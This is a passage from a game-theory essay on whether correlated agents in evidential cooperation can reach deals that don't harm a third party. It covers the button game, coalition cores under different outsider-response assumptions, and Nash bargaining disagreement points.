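- j's button takes $1 each from j and k, and gives i $3.
- k's button takes $1 from k, and gives i and j $1 each.

The players can also send each other money, dollar for dollar. As before, they choose without seeing one another's choices. These are some of the possible results:

| | i | j | k | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody presses** | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
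| **i and j press** | +$2 | +$2 | −$2 | +$2 |
| **All three press** | +$3 | +$3 | −$3 | +$3 |
| **All three press, and i and j each send k $2** | +$1 | +$1 | +$1 | +$3 |

i and j are playing Alice and Bob's game with each other, and k is the bystander. Each button adds $1 to the group's total, because i's and j's buttons each take $2 and pay out $3, while k's takes $1 and pays out $2. Sending money doesn't change the total, so the three players can never have more than $3 between them. No button pays k anything, so k can gain only if someone sends it money.

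### Why no deal suits all three

Without k, i and j can get $2 each by pressing their own buttons, so they have no reason to accept less in a deal that includes k. If k expects nobody to cooperate without it, it expects $0 from refusing and won't accept less than that. A deal that satisfies everyone therefore needs $2 + $2 + $0 = $4, but the three buttons produce only $3.

When all three press, k loses $3, so i and j together have to pay it $3 to bring it back to zero. That leaves them with $3 of their $6, or $1.50 each if they split it equally. Bringing k into the deal adds only $1 to the total, but i and j would have to make up the $2 that k loses when it is left out.

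An uneven split doesn't help. In a deal that gives i $2.50, j $0.50 and k nothing, i gets more than the $2 it would get from an even split with j alone. But if i and j ignored k and both pressed, they would have $4 to divide. If j then sent i $0.75, i would have $2.75 and j would have $1.25, so both would do better than in the deal. Finnveden concludes that for every three-way deal, either i and j would rather have left k out or k would rather nobody had cooperated.

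### How each player reasons

If k believes the all-or-nothing baseline, it will join only if the deal leaves it with at least $0, as in the last row of the table.

This is a bad position to take if i and j are going to press anyway, and k has little reason to think that its refusal is a sign of theirs. Their cooperation costs k $2, which is why k would refuse, and neither of them has that reason. By Oesterheld's rule, acting for a particular reason is no evidence about agents who don't share it.

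i could follow Finnveden's procedure and perhaps end up with $1. Or it could adopt a narrower rule: press its button for j's sake and do nothing for k. Since j's position is symmetric to i's, the rule should appeal to j for the same reasons. If i adopts it, j probably will too, and from i's point of view "that's all I want". When their choices match perfectly, i and j get $2 each, compared with an average of at most $1.50 in any deal that k would accept.

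Anyone who thinks correlated agents should cooperate will find this argument hard to dismiss, because it is the argument for cooperating with a twin, applied to two of the three players.

Agent i can prefer the narrower rule even if it is more weakly correlated than the general procedure. The correlation may be weaker because the narrower rule depends on who harms whom, while the argument for the general procedure doesn't depend on anyone's particular circumstances. But i needs only j to match it. If i's perceived influence on j is *c*, the narrower rule is worth 3*c* − 1 dollars to i, as paying was to Alice. Suppose the general procedure gave everyone $1 and i were certain that both of the others would follow it whenever i did. Even then, i would prefer the narrower rule if *c* were above 2/3.

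Weaker correlations can rule out a three-way deal while i and j still gain as a pair. If every player has a perceived influence of 0.5 on each of the others, the narrower rule is worth $0.50 each to i and j, who leave k's losses out of the calculation. But no three-way deal can leave all three expecting a gain. Whoever presses a button loses $1 for certain. The press brings the other two a net $2, but they count only half of this, because their own cooperation makes the press only 50 percentage points more likely. The expected gains and losses from each button therefore cancel out across the three players. Transfers reduce the total, since the sender counts the whole amount and the recipient counts half.

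Forming a pair of its own also wouldn't help k. If k presses its button for i's sake, k loses $1 and i gains $1, so i could repay k, but the two of them would be no better off together. The press would also give j $1 for nothing. Paying i to stop cooperating with j doesn't work either. If that stopped both harmful buttons, k would save $2 and i would lose $2, so k would have to give i everything it had saved.

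### Rival protocols

Finnveden's procedure compares only two options: following it and naively pursuing one's own values. With three parties, a smaller group can have its own rule, so a deal that is better for everyone than no cooperation can still be worse for some of them than that rule. For example, the deal that gives everyone $1 satisfies the procedure's conditions if the players are sufficiently correlated, but i and j can each get $2 under a rule of their own.

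Finnveden thinks a better version of the procedure would have to consider such rival protocols. But even then, it will find nothing to recommend in this game if a deal has to give i and j at least what they would get as a pair, and k at least what it would get if nobody cooperated. These requirements also depend on incompatible predictions, since the $2 that i and j each demand assumes that they will cooperate if k stays out, while k's demand for $0 assumes that they won't.

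If k instead expected to lose $2 by staying out, the three demands would add up to 2 + 2 − 2 = $2. The buttons would then produce $1 more than the players demanded, but k would still need a reason to think that helping made i and j more likely to pay k. Finnveden says he doesn't know how to express this in an abstract procedure.

The all-or-nothing baseline can also mislead when we use it to decide who takes part. One of Oesterheld's conditions for joining the compromise in ECL is that everyone does better when all cooperate than they would without cooperation. If an agent's values make her better off without any trades, he writes, there is no point in helping her. That seems reasonable if the others' trades don't affect her. But if i and j conclude that there is no point in helping k and keep trading with each other, k ends up with −$2 rather than $0.

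Maximising a common weighted sum of everyone's utilities, which Oesterheld recommends, does not settle the matter either. If every player's dollars have equal weight, all three players should press, because each press adds $1 to the sum. But the sum is $3 whether k ends up with −$3 or +$1, so it doesn't determine whether anyone should compensate k. If k's dollars have slightly more weight than the others', maximising the sum means sending k as much money as possible.

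### A case without payments

A third party can lose from others' cooperation without anyone taking anything from it. Treutlein describes a game in which players 1 and 2 each have a goal of their own, and player 3 benefits as a side effect when they pursue those goals. Players 1 and 2 can instead pursue something they both value, which does nothing for player 3. They also have an option that serves all three players. Player 3 can produce 5 units of utility for itself and has no useful way to help the others. The payoffs are:

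| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 and 2 pursue their own goals** | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| **1 and 2 pursue what they both value** | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| **1 and 2 choose the option that serves all three** | 6 | 6 | 17 |

Everyone does better in the last row than with no cooperation, so it looks like a good deal under the all-or-nothing baseline. But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by ignoring player 3 and pursuing what they both value, which leaves player 3 with 5 instead of 15. They have no other way to both get 8, so no outcome gives them that much while leaving player 3 as well off as it was without cooperation.

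Player 3 is in k's position, although what it loses is a benefit it used to receive from the others. The problem is therefore broader than the button game suggests, since a compromise between two parties can harm a third simply because they stop doing something that happened to benefit it. Treutlein notes that this kind of harm might prevent a compromise that includes everybody.

### How much harm it takes

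The problem disappears if i's and j's buttons take nothing from k. If only i and j press, they still get $2 each, and k has $0, the same as if nobody pressed. If all three press, i and j have $3 each and k has −$1, for a total of $5. The players' demands still add up to $4, which leaves $1 to share. If i and j each send k about $0.67, each player ends up about $0.33 better off than if k had stayed out.

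The all-or-nothing baseline is still false in this version, because i and j would cooperate without k. But the mistake doesn't harm k, since k would get $0 by staying out under either baseline. The division of the gains must still reflect what i and j can get alone, because an equal split of the $5 would give each player $1.67, and i and j would do better by leaving k out.

Now let i's and j's buttons each take *h* dollars from k. If all three press, the total is 5 − 2*h*, which covers the $4 they demand only if *h* is at most $0.50. The limit depends on k's button, which gives the others $2 at a cost of $1. That net gain of $1 is enough to compensate k only if i's and j's buttons take no more than $1 from it altogether. If k's button were worth more to the others, k could suffer more harm and a deal could still leave it with at least $0.

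### Whether fairness would protect k

Finnveden thinks that i and j are more likely to cooperate with each other at k's expense than to reach the outcome his procedure recommends. He allows that this might change in "a richer landscape" where treating people fairly matters and leaving k with less than $0 counts as unfair. He does not say why fairness would matter to agents who care only about their own payoffs.

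Oesterheld offers a possible reason, which is that looking for rules that benefit you by excluding other superrational agents is evidence that others are looking for rules that exclude you. He thinks it is safe to exclude agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all, because every superrational agent knows that this won't affect her, but any stronger restriction seems risky to him. This would count in k's favour, since k is willing to cooperate on acceptable terms.

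But this reason may be weak for an agent who knows that it is not in k's position. In Oesterheld's *donation ladder*, each person on a long list can either give the next person $5 or keep $2. If nobody knows their place on the list, each person probably has a predecessor who reasons in the same way, so giving is evidence that they will receive $5. If everyone knows their place, the first person has no predecessor and keeps the $2. The second person can predict this and has no reason to give either, and so on down the list. Oesterheld thinks that agents who committed themselves before learning their places could still cooperate.

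The same is true of the button game. Suppose the players could commit to a rule before learning their roles, and each role was equally likely. Excluding k would then be worth (2 + 2 − 2)/3, or about $0.67, to each player, while having everyone press and share the money equally would be worth $1. These figures assume that all the players adopt the same rule.

The roles may not be equally likely. If an agent expects to be in k's position with probability *p*, excluding k is worth 2(1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 2 − 4*p* dollars to it. This is more than $1 if *p* is below one quarter. An agent whose values are popular, and who rarely loses from others' cooperation, could therefore prefer a rule that excludes k even before it knows its role. An agent with unusual values would prefer the equal split, but its preference might be poor evidence about what agents with popular values will choose.

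Lukas Gloor's post on the CLR blog describes how such groups could form without anyone setting out to exclude others. He imagines four value systems that share one priority and four that share another, with each group mostly working on its own priority. He does not think a compromise should always include as many value systems as possible, because each one takes up some of the participants' limited attention. But he warns that some value systems could expect to be worse off if people settle for projects that are good for the compromise overall instead of looking for the best ones.

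Gloor's heuristic of not harming other cooperators' values for a small gain would rule out some of these projects. But it might not help k, because i and j each gain $2 by pressing if their choices match, and each press costs k only $1.

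## What outsiders do when a coalition forms

In the button game, k's best choice depends on whether i and j would keep cooperating without it. Game theorists who study coalitions met the same problem long ago. A *coalition* is a subset of the parties who coordinate their actions, and what it can achieve often depends on what everyone else does. Working out whether a coalition would do better by leaving an agreement therefore requires an assumption about how the others would respond.

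### Partition functions

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of coalitions describes a game by a *characteristic function*, which gives each coalition a single number, its worth. One number isn't enough for k alone, because k gets $0 if i and j act separately and −$2 if they cooperate.

Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, generalised the theory to cover such cases. A partition divides the players into separate coalitions, some of which may have only one member. A *partition function* gives the worth of a coalition in each partition that contains it. In the button game, if each coalition does whatever earns its members the most in total, the function looks like this:

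| Who acts together | Worth of each coalition |
|---|---|
| **Nobody** | $0 for each player |
| **i and j** | $4 for i and j, −$2 for k |
| **i and k** | $0 for i and k, $0 for j |
| **j and k** | $0 for j and k, $0 for i |
| **All three** | $3 |

(If k acts together with just one other player, pressing k's button moves $1 between them and earns the pair nothing. The table assumes that they don't press it.)

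A game has *negative externalities* if a coalition loses when others merge, and *positive externalities* if it gains. In the button game, k is $2 worse off when i and j form a coalition. No other pairing affects the player left out.

### Three assumptions about the response

The *core* is the set of outcomes from which no coalition can break away and make all its members better off. In a game with externalities, different assumptions about how outsiders respond can produce different cores.

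Economists often use assumptions that go back to Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*. Abe (2019), in *Stable Coalition Structures*, restates them directly in terms of partitions. Three of them matter here:

- Under *alpha*, a coalition breaks away only if it has a plan that benefits all its members however the outsiders arrange themselves.
- Under *gamma*, the partners it abandons split up and each acts alone.
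- Under *delta*, the abandoned partners stay together.

Hart and Kurz based gamma and delta on two procedures in which every player names the coalition it wants to belong to. Under gamma, a coalition forms only if all its members name it, and otherwise the players who named it end up alone. Under delta, players who name the same coalition end up together, even if other members of that coalition named a different one. Suppose i and j both name the coalition of all three players, while k names only itself. Then all three end up alone under gamma, while i and j end up together under delta.

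Gamma therefore corresponds to the all-or-nothing baseline, and delta to the exclusion baseline. The correspondence is exact only if everybody starts in one coalition. Abe gives an example with eight players in the coalitions {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}. If 3 and 4 leave to form a pair, gamma separates 1, 2, 5 and 6, but it leaves 7 and 8 together because nobody has left their coalition. The all-or-nothing baseline would separate 7 and 8 too.

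Another, more important difference is that in coalition theory, a player who leaves causes the outsiders to split up or regroup, whereas correlated agents have no such effect on each other.

### The core of the button game

The following calculation uses only the payoffs of Finnveden's game, but it is not his. Because the players can send each other money, a coalition can make all its members better off whenever its worth exceeds the total they receive from the agreement. Let the three players receive *x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub> and *x*<sub>k</sub>. If everyone presses, these add up to $3.

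If i and j break away as a pair, they can get $4. They will stay only if *x*<sub>i</sub> + *x*<sub>j</sub> is at least $4, so k can receive at most −$1.

Under gamma, k gets $0 if it leaves, because i and j then stop cooperating. These are the incompatible demands in Finnveden's argument. They add up to $4, so the core is empty.

Under delta, k gets −$2 by leaving, so it will accept any agreement that gives it at least −$2. Agreements that give k between −$2 and −$1 are therefore possible. For example, all three could press, with i and j each sending k $0.75. The payoffs would then be $2.25, $2.25 and −$1.50. Both i and j would get $0.25 more than they would as a pair, and k would get $0.50 more than it would by staying out.

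The only other restriction comes from k's option of leaving with i or j. Such a pair can get $0, so the agreement must give its members at least $0 in total. Therefore neither i nor j can receive more than $3. In the example, k and either partner receive $0.75 between them, so they have no reason to leave.

Alpha gives the same core as delta here. The worst thing i and j can do to k is press both their buttons, and they would do that anyway for their own benefit, so the outcome for k is the same whether or not they mean to punish it.

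Every outcome in this core is stable, but each leaves k at least $1 worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Agent k would accept such an outcome only because it expects to do even worse by refusing.

### Why environmental economists assume a break-up

Gamma seems a strange assumption for i and j, who would each lose $2 by separating. But it has serious defenders among researchers who study environmental agreements, where the externalities have the opposite sign.

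In *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, Chander and Tulkens (1997) consider countries whose production causes pollution that harms all of them. A country acting alone reduces its emissions until a further reduction would cost it more than the damage it would avoid. Countries in a coalition also count the damage to one another, so they reduce emissions further. Chander and Tulkens assume that every country outside the coalition acts alone and chooses its best response to the other countries' emissions.

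Chander and Tulkens preferred this assumption to alpha, under which outsiders would pollute as much as possible to hurt the coalition, even if that also hurt them. Karl-Göran Mäler had used an extreme version of alpha in his model of acid rain and found that every efficient outcome was in the core, which made the core useless for choosing between them. Chander and Tulkens also objected to assuming that outsiders keep their emissions unchanged when a coalition forms, since outsiders may do better by adjusting.

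Under the gamma assumption, the core contains an efficient agreement if either all countries value the environment in the same way or the value of a further improvement doesn't fall too much as pollution decreases. In this agreement, countries share the cost of reducing emissions according to how much each values a small further improvement.

An example with made-up numbers shows why the break-up matters. Suppose each of three countries can pay $1.50 to reduce emissions, and each reduction is worth $1 to every country, including the one that pays. No country will do this alone. If all three do it, each gains $3 − $1.50 = $1.50. If only two do it, each of them gains $0.50, and the third gains $2 without paying anything.

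Under gamma, a country that leaves the agreement gets $0, because the other two stop reducing emissions. Two countries that leave together get $0.50 each. Everyone does better in the full agreement, so it is in the core. Under delta, a country that leaves gets $2. Keeping all three countries in the agreement would then take $6, but the agreement produces only $4.50, so the core is empty.

The button game gives the opposite result, with an empty core under gamma and a nonempty one under delta. A country that leaves a pollution agreement benefits if the others go on cooperating, so the prospect of a break-up gives it a reason to stay, whereas k suffers if they go on cooperating and so has a reason to leave if they would break up. Chander and Tulkens remark in a footnote that a coalition generally does better when outsiders cooperate with one another, which makes gamma a somewhat pessimistic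 assumption, but for k it is the most optimistic one available.

In the example, the remaining countries would each lose $0.50 by splitting up, so they have a reason to stay together. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco assumed that they would, and concluded that only small coalitions would last. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, reply that staying together amounts to tolerating free riding. They argue that if the country that leaves is important, it is more rational for the others to threaten to split up, because the threat stops the country from leaving. They accept that the others might reasonably stay together if the country is too small to matter.

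Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, thought this threat was not credible. Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, defends gamma with a model in which coalitions can freely merge or break apart and care about final rather than immediate payoffs. A group might then split up at a temporary loss if doing so would lead everyone back to the full agreement.

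This defence doesn't work for the button game, even if it works for pollution. Splitting up would cost i and j $2 each and save k $2. That would reward k for leaving, so i and j have nothing to gain by threatening it. In Kóczy's *Stationary consistent equilibrium coalition structures constitute the recursive core*, whether a departure is profitable depends on which partition the remaining players form. If k leaves, i and j can have $4 between them by staying together or nothing by splitting up, so they will presumably stay together.

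### An unstable compromise without harm

Treutlein uses the core to study ECL because superrational agents could choose to cooperate with a subset of the others whenever that gave them more. If a compromise among everybody isn't in the core, each agent has to work out, without talking to anyone, which smaller group to cooperate with.

In one of his examples, each of players 1 and 2 can produce 3 units of utility for itself, 2.5 each for players 1 and 2, or 2 each for all three players. Player 3 can produce 3 for itself or 0.5 for each of the others. If all three pursue their own goals, they get 3 each. If players 1 and 2 help each other and ignore player 3, they get 5 each, while player 3 still gets 3.

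Treutlein calculates the outcome under the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the parties' gains from an agreement. Players 1 and 2 would put two thirds of their effort into the option that helps everyone and one third into the option that helps only the two of them. Players 1 and 2 would each receive about 4.33, and player 3 about 5.67. Player 3 would gain the most despite contributing the least, and players 1 and 2 would do better without player 3.

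This compromise is unstable, but the core contains the outcome in which players 1 and 2 get 5 each and player 3 gets 3. Player 3 neither gains nor loses from the others' cooperation, so it has no demand that conflicts with theirs.

### An empty core

The conflict appears in the game where player 3 benefits from the others' selfishness. Treutlein specifies what each option contributes to each player:

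| | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 pursues its own goal** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Player 2 pursues its own goal** | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Player 1 or 2 pursues their shared goal** | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Player 1 or 2 serves all three** | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Player 3 pursues its own goal** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pursue their own goals, which gives them 5, 5 and 15. Treutlein defines the *Nash equilibrium core* by assuming that players outside a coalition respond in this way. This is gamma again, since the outsiders stop cooperating and each does what is best for itself.

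On this assumption, player 3 can count on 15 if it leaves, while players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by leaving together. No outcome gives all three players at least these amounts.

An uneven agreement does not solve the problem. Players 1 and 2 will leave together only if both gain, so an agreement could give player 1 more than 8 and player 2 less. But if each gets at least the 5 it could have alone, at least one of them must put everything into their shared goal for the pair to have no way to improve on the agreement. That player contributes nothing to player 3, and the other contributes at most 5, so player 3 has at most 10, including its own 5. The core is therefore empty, even though the option that serves everyone would give all three more than they would get with no cooperation.

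### When the core is never empty

Treutlein then considers a response between a full break-up and deliberate punishment. Outsiders can form any coalitions they like, and each coalition chooses a *Pareto optimal* plan, meaning one that it cannot change to benefit a member without hurting another. Outsiders can then ignore a party's interests, but they can't do something wasteful just to harm it. Player *j* can count on an outsider *i* only for the least that *i* contributes to *j* under any Pareto optimal plan of any coalition *i* could belong to.

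Treutlein proves that under this assumption the core contains at least one outcome if utilities are *additively separable*, meaning that the players' contributions add up, as they do in Alice and Bob's game. He points out that someone who wants to maximize total welfare in the universe has utilities of this kind. Someone who cares about average welfare does not, because the effect of adding a happy person depends on how many others there are and how happy they are.

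When players 1 and 2 pursue their shared goal, their plan is Pareto optimal for the pair and contributes nothing to player 3. So player 3 can now count on only the 5 it produces itself. The outcome (8, 8, 5) is in the core, because no coalition can make all its members better off by leaving.

Player 3 gets exactly what it would have got if the others had ignored it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the harmed party gains anything by joining. In the button game, the core contains agreements that are better for k than exclusion, but only because k's button produces an extra dollar for the group; player 3 has nothing comparable to offer.

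Treutlein's assumption is also pessimistic. It takes the lowest contribution separately for each recipient, so a coalition of two might have to plan for an outsider who treats each member as badly as any Pareto optimal plan allows, even though there may be no single such plan that treats both members that badly. The assumption is still less pessimistic than alpha, since each of these contributions belongs to some plan that is efficient for the coalition making it.

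### Why the proof works

The proof uses Herbert Scarf's 1967 theorem that the core is nonempty if a game is *balanced*. With three players, this requires, among other things, that if each pair could secure its own members' payoffs from *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub>, then all three players together can provide all three payoffs at once.

To show that they can, let each player split its effort equally between the plans it would follow in its two pairs. Player 1 spends half its effort on its plan with player 2 and half on its plan with player 3, and the others do the same. Since contributions add up, player 1's payoff is the sum of what these half-efforts provide.

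Each pair that includes player 1 would give player 1 at least *x*<sub>1</sub>, including the minimum it expects from the outsider. Under the divided plan, player 1 receives half of what each of these pairs would provide, without the outsiders' minimum contributions. Players 2 and 3 also spend half their effort on the plan for their own pair. That plan is Pareto optimal for them, so it gives player 1 at least the minimum it was counting on from each. Together, these contributions give player 1 at least *x*<sub>1</sub>. The same argument applies to the other two players, and the general proof extends it to any collection of coalitions among which the players can divide their effort in this way.

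The argument depends on both of its assumptions. If contributions interacted, half the effort might not produce half the result. If an outsider expected more from a coalition than the coalition would give it, the last step would fail. This happens in the Nash equilibrium core, where player 3 expects 5 from each of the other two players, although they contribute nothing to player 3 when they cooperate as a pair. Player 3 assumes that they have stopped cooperating, but they can get 8 each only by cooperating.

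The button game also has additive payoffs, because each button does the same thing whatever the other players press. If i and j cooperate as a pair, each of them takes $1 from k. Under an assumption that allows for this, k gets −$2 for staying out and the core is nonempty, whereas under the all-or-nothing baseline k gets $0 and the core is empty.

### When nobody sees a departure

In ECL, nobody observes whether anyone else has joined, so if k refuses to cooperate, i and j can't respond by splitting up or staying together. Gamma and delta can only describe what k believes i and j are doing, given that k refuses.

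This rules out the argument that a threat to split up would deter k from leaving, which would fail anyway because k would welcome a split. Such a threat works because a country thinking of leaving an agreement expects the others to notice. Without that expectation, only the correlation itself could support the all-or-nothing baseline, and the correlation is doubtful here because i and j don't share k's reason for refusing.

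k's beliefs can fall between the two assumptions. Suppose k thinks that, if it refuses, i and j will cooperate with each other with probability *q*, and neither will cooperate with probability 1 − *q*. Refusing is then worth −2*q* dollars to k. Since i and j still want $4, an agreement has to provide 4 − 2*q* dollars in total. The $3 available is enough, and the core is therefore nonempty, if *q* is at least one half. At exactly one half, k has to accept a loss of $1.

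These calculations assume that if an agent joins an agreement, everyone will carry it out. For correlated agents, joining is at most evidence that the others will do their part. In the agreement that leaves k with −$1.50, k presses its button and relies on two payments of $0.75. k can't work out how likely those payments are if it joins from its belief about what happens if it refuses.

i and k can also have beliefs that seem incompatible but follow from the same consistent set of probabilities. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that all three players follow a common deal, a 9 percent chance that nobody cooperates, and a 1 percent chance that i and j cooperate as a pair while k refuses. If k refuses, the chance that i and j are cooperating is only 10 percent, which is close to the all-or-nothing baseline. But if i chooses to cooperate only with j, j is certain to do the same.

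Treutlein leaves open how agents should arrive at such beliefs, and suggests that one might model the process as a kind of bargaining. In this example, the 1 percent is implausible. Refusing is worth −$0.20 to k, so any deal it would accept leaves i and j with at most $3.20 between them, while they could have $4 as a pair. If they reason about their own interests at all, they are much more likely to pair up than these probabilities imply, so k has less reason to think that refusing would protect it.

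## What the parties fall back on: disagreement points and threats

When everyone would accept any of several agreements, the parties still have to choose one. For example, if i and j will cooperate without k, k will accept any payoff of at least −$2, and i and j will accept any agreement that leaves k with at most −$1. In bargaining theory, the choice depends on how much each party gains relative to a disagreement point. The baseline's second use is to supply this point, and even a small change in the baseline can move a lot of money.

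Correlated agents have to make the same choice without talking. Treutlein suggests that they look for a *Schelling point*, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If we would settle on a simple solution based on plausible principles, similar agents elsewhere may well do the same. He admits that this is a guess about psychology and that no game-theoretic result supports it.

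### The Nash bargaining solution

His main candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. Let *d*<sub>i</sub> be what party i gets without an agreement and *x*<sub>i</sub> what it gets with one. The solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product

(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>) × (*x*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (*x*<sub>n</sub> − *d*<sub>n</sub>),

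where no party may get less than its disagreement payoff.

In the game where Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5 and Bob can send Alice money, each has a perceived influence of 0.5. If Bob sends *t* dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5*t* − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − *t*. The product of these gains is largest when *t* is $2.25, halfway between Alice's minimum of $2 and Bob's maximum of $2.50. At $2.25, Alice expects to gain about $0.13 and Bob $0.25, whereas Finnveden's $2.33 gave both the same expected gain.

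The gains differ because the Nash solution ignores the units in which we measure them. If we counted Alice's gain in cents, every product would be a hundred times larger, but the best *t* would still be $2.25. We therefore don't need to put different parties' utilities on a common scale.

Another approach is to rescale everyone's utilities to the same variance and then maximise their sum. Treutlein rejects this because it can leave a party worse off than no compromise would. In his example, player 1 can give up 1 unit to provide player 2 with 3, and player 2 can do nothing useful in return. The two variances are already equal, so maximising the sum requires player 1 to give up the unit.

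Several sets of principles single out the Nash solution. One set requires that the outcome be efficient, not depend on units or on the parties' names, and not change when options nobody would have chosen are removed. These principles take the disagreement point as given. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of two people who take turns making offers, the disagreement point is whatever happens if the talks collapse, but correlated agents have no talks that could collapse.

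### What k loses when the zero point moves

In the button game, the players can send each other money, so the Nash solution gives each player its disagreement payoff plus a third of what remains of the $3 after everyone's disagreement payoffs are subtracted. The following figures come from applying this rule to Finnveden's payoffs; he does not calculate them himself.

If the disagreement point is that nobody cooperates, i, j and k have disagreement payoffs of ($0, $0, $0), and each ends up with $1. If it is that i and j cooperate without k, the disagreement payoffs are ($2, $2, −$2). These add up to $2, so $1 of the $3 total is left to divide equally, and the players end up with about $2.33, $2.33 and −$1.67. Player k gets about $2.67 less in the second case, although the buttons are the same.

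For a disagreement point in between, suppose that if the three don't reach an agreement, i and j cooperate as a pair with probability *q*, and otherwise nobody cooperates. The disagreement point is then (2*q*, 2*q*, −2*q*), and the Nash solution gives $(1 − 8*q*/3) to k and $(1 + 4*q*/3) to each of the others. k's payoff is below $0 once *q* is above 3/8, but i and j each get less than the $2 they could have as a pair until *q* reaches 3/4. Between those values, k loses money under the agreement, and i and j would still rather cooperate without k.

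This problem doesn't arise in standard bargaining theory, because the theory assumes an all-or-nothing baseline, in which a single refusal sends everyone to the disagreement point. Treutlein accepts that this assumption makes bargaining an imperfect model of ECL, where a smaller group can cooperate on its own.

### The Nash equilibrium as a disagreement point

The obvious disagreement point is the outcome if the agents' decisions weren't correlated. When payoffs are additive, everyone then does what is best for their own values, which is the Nash equilibrium. In the button game, nobody presses, so the disagreement point is (0, 0, 0).

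Treutlein thinks the equilibrium may be the wrong disagreement point, because of his game with an empty core, in which player 3 benefits from the others' selfishness. With the equilibrium as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution gives payoffs of (6, 6, 17), and players 1 and 2 put all their effort into the option that serves everyone. They would each prefer the 8 they can get by pursuing their shared goal.

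A party deciding whether to join needs to know what happens if it stays out. This may differ from the equilibrium, in which nobody takes correlations into account, because the others may still notice that they are correlated with each other.

### The threat point

In 1953, Nash proposed letting the players choose the disagreement point strategically. Each player first decides what it will do if there is no agreement, and the players then receive the Nash solution calculated from those decisions. At the *threat point*, neither player could get a better final deal by changing its own decision.

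Treutlein's example has two players. Player 1 chooses a row and gets the first payoff in each cell, and player 2 chooses a column and gets the second. (The names of the options are new.)

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Down** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Player 1 does better with Down whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best response to Down is Middle, so the equilibrium payoffs are (3, 3). With these as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is (4, 4).

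Now suppose that player 2 says it will choose Right if there is no agreement. Compared with the equilibrium, this would lower player 2's payoff by only 1 but player 1's by 6. Player 1's best response to Right is Down, which makes the threat point (−3, 2). With this threat point, the Nash solution is for player 1 to choose Up while player 2 chooses Left a quarter of the time and Middle otherwise. The average payoffs are then 2.5 for player 1 and 4.75 for player 2.

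Treutlein reports this outcome as (5.5, 2.75), but those numbers are gains over the threat point, (−3, 2). Adding the threat point gives payoffs of (2.5, 4.75). Player 1 therefore gets less than the 3 it would have had in equilibrium if the two had never tried to reach an agreement.

Nash defended this result with axioms, one of which is that a player can't benefit from losing options. This means that a player who acquires a new way of hurting someone should never do worse for having it.

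There are good reasons to doubt that threats matter here. The threat works only if player 2 can commit to choosing Right, because it would not want to choose Right if the talks actually failed. Treutlein also thinks it reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion, and agents who refuse won't measure their gains from a threatened outcome. In ECL, nobody can announce a threat. But he doesn't dismiss threats altogether, since agents who work out what they would have agreed to might also work out what they would have threatened.

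We also can't find the right disagreement point just by ruling out threats. Treutlein notes that whether a demand counts as extortion or as an ordinary trade depends on what would have happened otherwise. We would therefore need to know the disagreement point already to tell which demands are threats.

Whether threats count makes no difference to k. In the button game, raising someone else's disagreement payoff by $1 lowers your own final share by about $0.33, and lowering your own by $1 costs you about $0.67. If i threatened to press its button if there were no agreement, its own disagreement payoff would fall by $1 and the others' would rise by $2 in total, leaving i about $1.33 worse off. The same is true of j and k, so nobody has a useful threat. The threat point is therefore (0, 0, 0), and each player gets $1 again. The danger to k is that i and j will press because they profit from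 it, which a ban on threats would not prevent.

### Treutlein's alternative

Treutlein proposes a disagreement point based on an assumption from his proof about the core, that outsiders can cooperate among themselves but cannot make threats. Each party's disagreement payoff is the most it could get alone if all the others followed the efficient plan that helps it least. He says this disagreement point guarantees a stable outcome.

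In the game with player 3, each player can count on only the 5 it can produce for itself, so the disagreement point is (5, 5, 5).

We can calculate the Nash solution from this point using Treutlein's payoffs, though he doesn't do so himself. Suppose players 1 and 2 put a fraction *b* of their effort into their shared goal and the rest into the option that serves everyone. Each of them then gains 1 + 2*b*, and player 3 gains 12(1 − *b*). The product (1 + 2*b*)² × 12(1 − *b*) is largest when *b* is one half, which gives players 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 7, 7 and 11. Players 1 and 2 can still leave and get 8 each, so the outcome is unstable.

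The proposal also fails in his other three-player example, where players 1 and 2 can get 5 each by ignoring player 3. In that game, each player can count on a payoff of 3, the same as in equilibrium, so the Nash solution is the same unstable outcome as before.

He is right that if the disagreement point is in the core, so is the Nash solution. Nobody gets less from the Nash solution than at the disagreement point, so a coalition that could make all its members better off than under the solution could also make them better off than at the disagreement point. But his proposal is based only on what each party can secure alone. Players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by working together, so (5, 5, 5) is not in the core.

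The three fallbacks also can't all occur together. Player 3 is left with 5 only if the others put everything into their shared goal, in which case they have 8 each. The button game has the same problem, because the proposal gives (0, 0, −2), but k can lose $2 to the others' buttons only if i and j gain $2 each. Starting from (0, 0, −2), the players would get about $1.67, $1.67 and −$0.33, and i and j would again do better as a pair.

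If we start from a point already in the core, such as (8, 8, 5), nothing is left to divide, because nobody can gain without someone else losing. Treutlein lists the choice of a stable bargaining solution as an open question.

### The ROSE value

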